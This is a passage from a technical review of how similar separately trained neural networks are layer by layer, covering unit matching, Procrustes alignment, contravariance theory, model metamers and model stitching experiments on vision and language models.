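| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.17 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.37 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.43 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.48 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.48 |

Most channels recur in the first layer, but only about 30 of 384 do in the fourth. Li and colleagues suggest that the poor matches in the middle layers may be related to the training difficulty that Yosinski and colleagues found there in 2014.

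The predictions worked well only in the first two layers. With a penalty that pushed most weights to zero, predicting a conv1 channel took an average of 4.7 channels from the other network, and predicting a conv2 channel took 2.5. So small groups of channels in the two networks represent similar information, even where single channels do not correspond. Li and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about conv3 to conv5, because they did not know why the predictions failed. The training of the predictor may explain the failure, since in those layers a mild penalty on the weights lowered the error (from 0.478 to 0.423 in conv4), although a predictor without the penalty could have found the same weights.

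### Regression, rotation and reordering

Ten years later, Kapoor and colleagues compared networks using three kinds of matching. Let X and Y be the tables of activations from two networks for the same images. In each case they looked for the matrix M that minimizes the squared error between XM and Y, and the three kinds differ in which matrices they allow.

- Linear regression allows any M, so each unit of Y may be any weighted sum of the units of X.
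- Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, which keep all distances between images the same.
- Unit matching allows only reorderings, so each unit of Y gets exactly one unit of X.

Between two layers of 512 channels each, a regression has 262,144 adjustable weights and a rotation has 130,816 degrees of freedom, while a reordering has no adjustable weights. The score is the average correlation between the units of Y, the layer being predicted, and their predicted values.

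The four-image example used for CKA also shows how the three scores can differ. Network 1 has two units, a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1).

| Units in network 2 | Regression | Rotation | Unit matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| a and a + b | 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The second row is network 1 rotated by 45 degrees, so the distances between images stay the same but neither unit has an exact counterpart. In the third row the distances change as well. All three regression scores are 1 because a and b can be recovered from each pair. A regression score below 1 would mean that no weighted sum of network 1's units fully reproduces network 2's responses.

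One-to-one matching needs layers of equal width. For layers of different widths, Kapoor and colleagues use the soft-matching score, introduced in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023). It lets a unit split its weight among several partners, but every unit in a layer has the same total weight. Li and colleagues imagine one network with six filters for human faces and another with five. One-to-one matching pairs five of the six well and leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. If these filters made up their whole layers, soft matching would give each of the six a weight of 1/6 and each of the five a weight of 1/5, so each of the five could be matched with one whole filter and a fifth of the remaining one. Unlike semi-matching, soft matching gives the same score in both directions.

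### The scores by depth

The audit's main experiments use four convolutional designs, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG16 and VGG19, although its abstract mentions dozens of vision models and thousands of layer pairs. For each design, Kapoor and colleagues trained two networks from different seeds on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet, 16 in total, and compared every convolutional layer with its counterpart. Supplementary experiments add a ResNet-50 trained without labels, a vision transformer and some language models.

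Kapoor and colleagues kept only the activation at the centre of the image from each channel, so each layer has one column per channel. This avoids the very large tables that inflate similarity scores when every position counts as a unit. However, a feature that sits a few positions off centre in one network counts as a disagreement, and they acknowledge that they may underestimate agreement as a result. They fitted each M on four-fifths of the images and scored it on the rest, so fitting noise doesn't raise the regression scores.

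Under all three kinds of matching, agreement was highest in the earliest layers and fell gradually with depth, on both datasets. Regression did only slightly better than rotation, so two instances of a network arrange images at nearly the same relative distances, apart from whatever part of the layer no linear map can recover. Matching single units instead of using rotation lowered agreement much more. Kapoor and colleagues plot the regression and rotation scores as curves and report that deep layers stay above 0.5. This can only refer to regression or rotation, because the worst layer of every network scored between 0.20 and 0.29 under unit matching. If it holds for rotation, matching single units lowers the score by at least 0.2 in those layers.

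The small gap between regression and rotation means that, in these networks, a rotation can align most of what a linear map can. This matters for the dispute between CCA and CKA, which could in principle give very different answers about the same pair of layers. CCA's failures in the 2019 matching test were probably due more to the number of columns and to noisy directions than to large linear distortions between networks.

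Across different designs, early layers matched early layers and late layers matched late layers, under both rotation and soft matching. Not every kind of network showed the decline with depth. Instances of the language model Pythia-160m, compared on a set of English sentences, agreed about as well in their last layers as in their first.

### Do single units recur?

Even a unit-matching score of 0.7 may not be strong evidence that the same units appear in both networks. If most channels in a layer respond partly to a shared property such as brightness, almost any two of them will correlate. Kapoor and colleagues tested for this by applying a random rotation to one network's activations and matching the units again. The rotation destroys any special role of single units, so the score would stay the same if they had none to begin with.

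| Network and training set | Unit matching, worst to best layer | After a random rotation | Original score above rotated score, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25–0.75 | 0.22–0.69 | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.25–0.83 | 0.24–0.83 | −3% to 35% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.28–0.77 | 0.24–0.66 | 6% to 64% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.27–0.76 | 0.23–0.68 | 2% to 35% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 | 10% to 202% |
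| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 | 42% to 90% |

The figures in the last column make sense as the percentage by which the original score exceeds the rotated one. Kapoor and colleagues call them drops, but a score cannot drop by 202%. In one layer of the ImageNet ResNet-18, the original units matched three times as well as the rotated ones.

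Networks therefore share some individual units, and more clearly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. But the rotated scores are high too. The best layer of the ImageNet ResNet-50 scored 0.79, and it still scored 0.74 after a rotation had mixed its units, so only the difference of about 0.05 is evidence of shared units.

In the vision transformer, rotation made no detectable difference in any layer. Its instances aligned well under rotation, and their agreement fell with depth as in the convolutional networks, but the coordinates of each instance's class token seemed arbitrary.

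### Units without a partner

Averaging over forced pairs can also give the same score to layers that match in different ways. Suppose that 60 of a layer's 100 units have a counterpart correlated at 0.9 and the other 40 have none, so matching assigns them partners at 0.1. The layer scores 0.58. A layer in which every unit has a counterpart at 0.58 gets the same score, although most units in the first layer have a close counterpart and none in the second do. When the average falls with depth, it could be because fewer units have counterparts or because the counterparts are less similar.

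*Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, ICLR 2026) extends soft matching so that a set share of the total weight may stay unmatched. The distance is still sensitive to rotation, and it can be used to rank units by how well they align across networks without recomputing the whole match for each one. In the example, matching 60% of the weight would give 0.9 and leave the remaining 40 units unmatched.

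The result depends on how large a share has to match, since a small enough share makes any two layers look alike. Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, describes the rule for choosing the share as an L-curve heuristic. In general, this means plotting the matching cost against the share matched and picking the corner where the cost starts to climb steeply. If the cost climbs smoothly, there is no clear corner and the choice is more arbitrary.

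Two networks can also share features and still have a low unit score. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by using each unit for several features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, hypothesise that two networks may hold the same features but combine them differently in their units, which would interfere with both unit matching and regression. For regression, this is plausible when there are more features than units. For example, two units cannot represent three independent features separately, and if two networks mix the three in different proportions, weighted sums of one network's units generally cannot reproduce the other network's units exactly.

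### When a task should force units to agree

Single units recur because each unit applies the fixed function f to its own total, separately from the other units. The argument for ignoring rotations doesn't explain this recurrence, because if the next layer can undo a rotation, every rotated version of a layer should be as good as the original.

The usual f replaces negative numbers with zero. If a layer has two units with totals z₁ and z₂, the next layer's totals, plotted against z₁ and z₂, are flat surfaces with creases along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. In a second network whose totals are the same numbers rotated by 45 degrees, the creases are along z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂. A linear map can't move a crease, so the two networks can be rotations of each other at this layer or linearly related at the next, but in general not both.

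Yamins and Nayebi turn this into a theorem in *Contravariance Theory*. They call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one into the other for every input in the task, and strongly aligned if the units themselves correspond, up to order and scale. The theorem needs weak alignment at two adjacent layers, and it covers only units that the task uses. A unit counts as used if the task's inputs put its total on both sides of zero and the next layer gives its output some weight. Let d be the number of units in the layer, and let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can reach a given loss. Then

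share of units that match exactly ≥ m / d.

Here m measures how hard the task is. If a layer has 512 units and solving the task requires using at least 384 of them, at least 75% of the units must match. If the task requires only 128, the guaranteed match is 25%.

A second group of theorems assumes only that two minimal solutions to a hard enough task are linearly equivalent at the final layer. This equivalence then "zippers" down through all the layers below, where single units match too. Both results also have versions that allow small errors in the linear fit, and many units must still match approximately.

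The theory accounts well for the difference between the two kinds of architecture. In a convolutional network, f acts on the channels that Kapoor and colleagues compared. In a transformer, f acts inside the feedforward step, but the class token they compared is the block's output, where there are no creases to fix the axes. The theory also fits the linear network of Braun and colleagues. Without f, no unit is used in the required sense, and equal performance left the middle layer almost unconstrained.

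It is less certain how much this explains about real vision networks. The deep layers in the audit are not close to linearly equivalent, and the tunnel experiments showed that networks in ordinary use are far from minimal. The bound also weakens as a layer gets wider, since m stays the same and d grows, while Morcos and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks agree more. Agreement above a lower bound doesn't contradict it, but this agreement needs another explanation. The zippering argument also begins at the final layers, where separately trained networks were least alike in the audit.

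### Agreement after one epoch

Kapoor and colleagues also measured agreement during training, comparing two instances under rotation after each of the first ten epochs. The networks had nearly all the agreement they would ever reach after the first epoch, out of 80 on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR-100, though accuracy kept rising long afterwards. In the transformer, agreement did not increase systematically after epoch 1 of 25, except in the input embedding. For the language models, agreement peaked at around 8 to 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, while next-word prediction kept improving up to 300 billion.

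Two networks could look alike throughout training because they pass through the same stages at the same time, even when neither is near its final form. To check this, Kapoor and colleagues compared the partly trained networks with a fully trained one. Most of the rise in alignment again came in the first epoch. Alignment in the lowest layers changed little throughout training, because even an untrained first layer is close to a linear map of the pixels, and two such maps align easily.

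Kapoor and colleagues take these results as evidence against the idea that networks converge because a hard task leaves few good solutions. If that were the cause, they argue, agreement should grow as the networks approach the solution. They instead attribute the convergence to the image statistics and architectural biases that the networks share from the start.

The timing is evidence against a late, gradual convergence on the final solution, but it is weaker evidence that the task plays no part. One epoch of ImageNet contains roughly 1,280 labelled photographs of each class, enough for a network to learn a good deal about its labels. Kapoor and colleagues did not determine when within the epoch the agreement appears. The ResNet-50 trained without labels behaved the same way, so class labels aren't necessary, but that network had its own training objective.

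Training on random labels separates the two explanations better. In the 2018 comparison by Morcos and colleagues, true labels increased agreement only in the later layers, so the images alone seem to account for agreement in the early layers, and the task contributes something in the later ones. The theorems in *Contravariance Theory* don't predict when agreement should appear, because they describe networks that have already solved the task.

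Kapoor and colleagues add that their measures may miss later changes. By Mehrer and colleagues' measure, consistency in the last layer even fell after the first epoch. Longer training did not bring the networks closer together by either group's measures.

### Seventeen kinds of unfamiliar image

All these scores were computed on familiar kinds of images, which can hide a difference between two units. Suppose that two low-level measurements, u and v, are always equal in photographs. If a unit in one network computes 2u and a unit in the other computes u + v, their activations are identical for every photograph. But for an image with u = 1 and v = −1, the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 0.

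Kapoor and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison of ImageNet networks on 17 sets of out-of-distribution images showing objects from 16 broad classes, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Some sets contain sketches, silhouettes or outlines. Others contain photographs altered by inverting the colours, changing the contrast, removing fine or coarse detail, rotating the picture, adding noise, or giving one object the texture of another.

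Under rotation matching, the early layers of two instances agreed about as well on these unfamiliar images as on ordinary ones. The later layers agreed less well on the unfamiliar images, and the gap widened with depth. In the late layers, the networks agreed better on the image sets where they stayed accurate. This relationship was almost absent in the first layer and strengthened steadily with depth. The two networks trained without labels showed the same widening gap.

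This is the most direct evidence so far that part of the divergence in deep layers is real, because a fault in the score would have to affect the same layers differently for sketches than for photographs. A difference in the number of images might have that effect. Kapoor and colleagues do not list how many images each set contains, and when a set has few images compared with the number of channels, the data determine the best rotation poorly, especially in the widest layers, which are usually the late ones. The comparison is worth repeating with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images.

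They infer that fine-tuning only the later layers might help networks cope with unfamiliar images. For pixel shifts such as noise and blur, however, Lee and colleagues got the best results by tuning the first block. Agreement between early layers shows that both networks respond to a noisy image in the same way, but that response may not suit the layers above.

### Images built to match one network's late layers

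Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, had already reached a similar result by constructing unfamiliar images instead of collecting them. They recorded a network's activations at one stage for a natural image, then started a second image from white noise. Keeping the network's weights fixed, they used gradient descent to change the second image's pixels until its activations at that stage nearly equalled those of the first. They called the final image a model metamer, after the colour scientists' term for physically different stimuli that look the same.

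If two images produce the same activations at one stage, their activations also match at every later stage, so the network gives both images the same label. In the example above, any image with u = 1 is a metamer for the first network's unit, whatever its v, but the second network's unit would respond differently to most of these images. A metamer shows which differences between images a layer has discarded, and presenting it to a second network tests whether that network discards the same ones.

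Feather and colleagues accepted an image as a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of random pairs of natural images matched each other, by three measures, and if the network classified it like the original. They then tested each network's metamers on the other networks in their collection (28 others for the standard ResNet-50). Metamers from the standard ResNet-50's early stages closely resembled the original photographs, but those from its late stages mostly looked like noise, and the other networks generally failed to recognise them. ResNet-50s trained without labels gave the same result.

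People also failed to recognise many of the metamers. In tests with ten vision models, groups of 21 or 22 participants chose one of 16 categories for each image, and their accuracy fell to near chance, about 6%, for the latest stages. Five of those models had been pretrained on larger datasets, which didn't help. Across 219 stages of the vision models, the metamers that people recognised were largely the ones that other networks recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a late layer ignores is specific to the individual network, and that the task doesn't require the network to ignore it.

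Some changes to training reduced this. In adversarial training, the network learns from images with small changes chosen to make it fail. Metamers from these networks were significantly easier for both people and other networks to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size had no such benefit for people. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of a network's peculiarities, since replacing them with new ones would not have made the metamers easier for other networks to recognise. A network's accuracy on unfamiliar images did not correlate significantly with how recognisable its metamers were, with rank correlations of −0.16 on one benchmark and −0.17 on another.

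In the metamer experiment, Feather and colleagues compared networks of different designs and training methods, so their result does not show how much two seeds of one design would disagree. Their images are also extreme, because the search can end at any image that the network can't tell apart from the original. A failure on such an image proves that two late layers compute different functions, but not that they would differ on a sketch or a blurred photograph. The audit tested sketches and blurred photographs and found a milder form of this divergence between instances of one network.

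## Joining the bottom of one network to the top of another

Similarity indices and unit matching compare activations, but they do not test whether one network could work with another's activations in place of its own. Model stitching does. The researcher cuts two trained networks, A and B, at chosen layers and joins the bottom of B to the top of A through a new connecting layer, called the stitching layer. In a convolutional network this is usually a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same weighted sums, plus a constant, at every position. The weights of A and B stay frozen, and gradient descent trains only the stitching layer, normally on the labels of the original task. For an image x, the joined network computes

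h(x) = A_top(M · B_bottom(x) + c),

where M and c are the weights and constants of the stitching layer. The last step is to compare the accuracy of h on test images with that of A. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the increase in error the stitching penalty.

M and c together have 262,656 weights when they join two layers of 512 channels, compared with about 11 million in a whole ResNet-18. Retraining all the layers above the cut, as in the 2014 transfer test, gives the network far more capacity to compensate for unsuitable features. Bansal and colleagues found that a test that fine-tunes the top could even fail to distinguish a trained bottom from a random one.

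The four-image example shows how stitching differs from a similarity score. The layers X = [a, b] and Y = [a, 0.1b] have a CKA of only 0.71, but a stitching layer that multiplies Y's second unit by ten gives X's upper layers exactly their usual input. Y and Z = [a, 0.1c] have a CKA of 0.9999, yet no weighted sum of a and c gives b. Joining Y's upper layers to Z will generally reduce accuracy if those layers rely on b, but not if they ignore it.

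Stitching may also work in only one direction, with B's layer working as input to A's upper layers even when the reverse fails. It is more sensitive than CKA to spatial position. Shuffling a layer's spatial positions in the same way for every image leaves CKA unchanged, but a 1 × 1 convolution cannot undo the shuffle.

### AlexNet with borrowed lower layers

The method comes from *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014). They kept the top of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and replaced its lower layers with those of three other networks of similar design. One of these was also trained on ImageNet, one on Places (photographs of scenes), and one on a mixture of the two. They trained each stitching layer on ImageNet. The original AlexNet had an error of 43%, and the table shows how many percentage points each replacement reduced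 accuracy by.

| Replaced layers | Lower layers trained on ImageNet | Trained on the mixture | Trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| conv1–conv2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| conv1–conv3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| conv1–conv4 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| conv1–conv5 | 7 | 9 | 22 |

Without a stitching layer, the error was above 99%, because the channels of separately trained networks don't correspond. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the first two layers are generic and that conv5 is more specific to its task.

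The ImageNet column works like a selffer control. Two networks trained on the same data lose 7 points when joined at conv5, so about 15 of the 22 points lost with Places come from the change of training data. The loss from that change grows with depth, from 0 points at conv1 to 1, 4, 8 and 15 at conv2 through conv5. The figures come from one network of each kind, and the designs differed slightly, so differences of a point or two mean little.

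Lenc and Vedaldi computed no similarity score, but Li and colleagues compared AlexNet-type networks in 2015 and found that conv4 channels matched worst. Even weighted sums of another network's channels could hardly predict them. Yet AlexNet lost only 3 points of accuracy when it used conv4 layers from a separately trained ImageNet network. The way Li and colleagues trained their predictors may partly explain this discrepancy. Csiszárik and colleagues attribute such failures to training that gets stuck at poor solutions, and in 2021 they avoided most of them by starting from the exact least-squares solution.

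### Seeds, widths and training without labels

Bansal and colleagues stitched networks together at the boundaries between blocks. They began with pairs trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random seed, using three widths of ResNet-18, a 164-layer ResNet, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. At every depth, the joined network's error was at most 3 points higher than that of the originals. Networks trained on separate halves of the data gave similar results. CKA between such pairs varied widely and in some cases fell to 0.

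Deep layers were interchangeable here even where CKA scores indicated that they were completely different. The block structure of very large networks probably contributes to the lowest scores. A stitching layer can largely ignore the few dominant images' effect on the activations if the upper layers don't depend on it.

Training without labels made little difference either. Bansal and colleagues joined the lower layers of self-supervised ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet to the upper layers of one trained with labels, and the penalty was at most 5 points at any depth. In a smaller experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3 points, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

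Changing the labels mattered in the deeper layers. Networks were trained on CIFAR-10 images with poorer labels, either just "object" or "animal", or with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels replaced by random ones. Their lower layers were then joined to a network trained on the normal ten classes. The first half of the layers worked as well as the normal network's own, except when all the labels were random, but later layers worked less well.

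Joining wider networks to narrower ones could improve accuracy, but not the reverse, although CKA between the narrowest and widest was between 0.7 and 0.9. Layers trained on 5,000 images did about as well as layers trained on 25,000 when the cut was near the bottom, but much worse when it was in the middle. In a follow-up, Bansal and colleagues trained the first three and last three layers on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full set. The result was within 2 points of a network trained normally.

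To check whether the stitching layer might learn the task by itself, they joined the bottom of an untrained network to a trained top. The penalty was high, especially at deep cuts. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes the same control for measuring unwanted learning. It also shows in theory that kernel alignment, the similarity score that CKA computes after centring, can bound the error after stitching. High alignment therefore limits the error, but a stitch may still work when alignment is low.

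### Matching the activations or matching the labels

A stitching layer can also be fitted without labels. Direct matching finds the M and c that bring B's activations as close as possible to A's on the same images, which is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Training the layer on the labels or on A's predictions is called task-loss matching.

Csiszárik and colleagues compared direct matching and task-loss matching in 2021 on pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights. They used Tiny-10, a ResNet-20, and Inception V1 trained to recognise attributes of celebrity faces. On ResNet-20, task-loss matching recovered nearly all of the accuracy at almost every layer. Direct matching did well on nearly every layer of Tiny-10 and in roughly the first half of ResNet-20's blocks, but accuracy collapsed at several other layers. The worst task-loss result in any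 of their experiments came after the first convolution of ResNet-20, where the joined network kept 80% of its normal accuracy. This is surprising because all the other evidence suggests that the first layer is the most similar across networks. Part of the reason may be that the layer is narrow, since accuracy after stitching rose with width at the layers they tested.

CKA between the stitched activations and the receiving network's own activations was fairly high, averaging 0.92 across layers for the ResNets and 0.88 for Tiny-10. But at layer 3 of Tiny-10, CKA fell as the stitching layer trained, while the joined network's predictions improved. The distance to A's activations had to grow, because training began at the closest possible match.

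They then joined a trained network to itself with a stitching layer that initially changed nothing, and trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7 and accuracy hardly moved. So the upper layers can receive activations that look rather different from the usual ones with almost no loss of accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues take this as a warning about CKA, but it applies equally to stitching, because a joined network may get the right answers from activations that neither network would ever produce.

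### How a stitch can succeed without a match

Suppose B's layer already maps the images of each of ten classes to a tight cluster. Unless the cluster centres are arranged in a special way, such as three on one line, a linear map plus a constant can send them to any ten targets. The stitching layer therefore only has to send each cluster to some activation that A's upper layers label correctly, whether or not B separated the classes by the same features as A. In a convolutional layer, the map is the same at every position, which somewhat limits where it can send the clusters.

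The control with an untrained bottom does not rule out this objection. It shows that the stitching layer can't separate the classes on its own, but a trained bottom has often separated them already, most thoroughly in its deep layers. The objection is therefore strongest for the deep layers, whose divergence is in dispute.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) reported a first sign of the problem in *Model Stitching*. In small ResNets, they could join a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the stitching layer was producing a different representation that happened to give similar results.

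Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested this suspicion in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and joined every layer to every other, both within a network and between networks. Within a network, the best replacement for layer 5, for example, should be layer 5. Between two networks with different seeds, it should be the layer in the same position, as in Kornblith and colleagues' 2019 matching test. The table shows how often each method identified the expected layer.

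| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 (%) | Same network, transformer (%) | Two networks, ResNet-18 (%) | Two networks, transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, scored by accuracy | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |

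Guessing would pick the right block 12.5% of the time among the ResNet's eight and 8.3% of the time among the transformer's twelve. Task-loss matching often found a layer that replaced layer 5 better than layer 5 itself did, which makes no sense for a measure of similarity. Every method did poorly between two transformers, so only the ResNet results provide much evidence about agreement between seeds.

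To check whether the upper layers were receiving normal activations, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from those caused by unrelated images. They then ran the detectors on the stitching layers' output. A score of 0.5 means the detector can't distinguish the two, and 1 means it always can. Under task-loss matching, scores were close to 1 except when early layers were joined to themselves or to their counterparts. Towards the end of the ResNets, even corresponding layers produced abnormal activations. With direct matching, accuracy was high only when the activations looked normal.

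These abnormal activations don't prove that the late layers differ, because the detector sometimes flagged a layer joined to itself. In those cases, training started from the perfect stitching layer, one that changes nothing, and moved away from it because other solutions gave a lower error. So task-loss matching may overlook a good match that exists, and high accuracy doesn't show which kind of solution training found.

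Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching instead. In tests like those of Ding and colleagues, it tracked differences in linear-probe accuracy more consistently than CKA did. For example, when they removed components from late ResNet layers on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.92 for direct matching and 0.72 for CKA. On ImageNet, however, direct matching between layers of a single network gave very low accuracies near the top, especially in transformers, and they could only guess at the reason. They accept that task-loss matching can provide evidence that two layers differ.

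### Colours, birdsong and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined networks that they knew had learned different things. They trained one ResNet-18 to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds and another to recognise the background colour regardless of the digit. Then they joined the two using images in which each digit always had its own colour. At every cut, the joined network did better than the digit network alone.

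The colour network could still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain coloured squares and joined it to a digit network, using only coloured squares to train and test the stitching layer. Accuracy was 100% at every cut, compared with 99% for the digit network on digits. They then replaced the lower network with ten random vectors, feeding 6,000 noisy copies of each straight into the stitching layer, and accuracy was again 100%.

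Larger networks gave more varied results. The table shows the percentage accuracy of joined ResNet-50s on the data used for the lower part. Each network is cut before the block named in the column heading. The last column gives the accuracy that Smith and colleagues required for success.

| Lower part → upper part | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
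| Random clusters → ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The birdsong network identified ten kinds of bird from spectrograms of their songs. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer predicts the class, so a network has to rely on shape.

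The birdsong result is weaker than it sounds because, by this measure, stitching succeeds only at the last cut. The upper part there is just a linear classifier, so adding a linear stitching layer below it gives another linear classifier. If the original classifier's weights for the ten classes are linearly independent, the stitching layer can turn it into any linear classifier. A stitch at this cut is therefore a linear probe of the lower network and gives no information about the upper one.

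The random clusters are the better evidence because they worked from the third block onward, with several nonlinear blocks still above the cut. But they are far better separated than a real network's representations at that depth, so the experiment shows more about which inputs upper layers can use than about joining two ordinary networks. When Smith and colleagues made the clusters noisier and less separable, accuracy fell. They think clustering explains most of their successes.

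In another experiment, they joined a digit network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that the joined network had to call a 7 an 8. The stitching layer learned this, most easily at the later layers, where a simple linear change can move one class's cluster to the place that the upper layers classify as another.

They also question whether a gain in accuracy shows a better representation. At some layers the digit and colour networks each improved the other, and a digit network joined to itself also gained accuracy. This weakens the 2021 results on width and training data, though less for width, where the gain went in only one direction.

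### Training the stitch on images that one network can't tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, agree that Smith and colleagues' high scores are misleading but argue that stitching is worth repairing. They attribute the problem to ordinary stitching never checking whether the two networks are insensitive to the same changes in their input.

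Their method trains the stitching layer on synthetic images, made much like Feather and colleagues' metamers, that produce nearly the same response in the lower network as real photographs do. The training target is the complete upper network's response to these synthetic images, and the joined network is then tested on real photographs. Suppose the lower network has learned colour and the upper one shape. A synthetic counterpart of a red 7 must be red but need not contain a 7, so the shape network's response to it is arbitrary, and the stitching layer learns to reproduce that response. On real images the joined network then behaves unlike the shape network, and the score is low. If both networks are insensitive to the same differences, the synthetic images work as well as real ones for training and the score stays high.

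The stitching layer's training target has to come from the upper network, because training on the true labels alone would not capture how that network responds to the synthetic images. Athanasiadis and colleagues also consider task-loss matching too forgiving and direct matching too harsh, since direct matching penalises every difference in activations, including those that later layers ignore. They suggest a compromise that matches the activations at the cut and at each later layer up to the one below the classifier.

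They report that the new training separated networks that relied on different cues, and that ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial changes were less alike than earlier stitching had suggested. The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on ten low-resolution ImageNet classes. They acknowledge that there is no independent measure of how similar two networks are, so they judge the method by whether it gives the expected results in cases where the answer seems obvious. Feather and colleagues' late-stage metamers carried over badly to other networks, so this stricter test would probably find more divergence in deep layers than ordinary stitching did.

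### Successful and failed stitches as evidence

The 2021 successes at deep cuts show that a linear map can convert one network's deep activations into inputs that another network's upper layers classify correctly. In the last few layers, where the classes are already well separated, this adds little to what a linear probe would show. It also doesn't contradict a low CKA score, because two networks may separate cats from trucks equally well and still place individual cats quite differently, as Mehrer and colleagues found with their distance tables in 2020.

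A successful join is stronger evidence that the two networks have similar representations when it is nearer the bottom. The classes are not yet separated there, so the upper layers still have most of the processing to do and need inputs that preserve the right details. Success with direct matching is strong evidence at any depth, because the upper layers then receive activations close to their own. On this evidence, corresponding layers of small CIFAR-10 networks have similar representations from the bottom to well into the middle. Above that, direct matching gives good results in Tiny-10 but collapses in ResNet-20.

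Failed stitches need to be compared with a control, because training may not find the best stitching layer. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that the accuracy of a trained stitch is therefore only a lower bound, and Smith and colleagues, who trained theirs for 20 epochs without tuning, say the same of their failures at early blocks. Starting from the least-squares solution reduces this risk, and stitching together networks trained on the same task from different seeds measures how much accuracy the procedure itself loses. Task-loss matching is so permissive that if it still fails by a wide margin, the layers probably do differ. For example, AlexNet lost 22 points with conv5 layers from Places, against 7 with layers from ImageNet. A failure of direct matching alone is much weaker evidence, since the mismatch may lie in directions that the upper layers never use.
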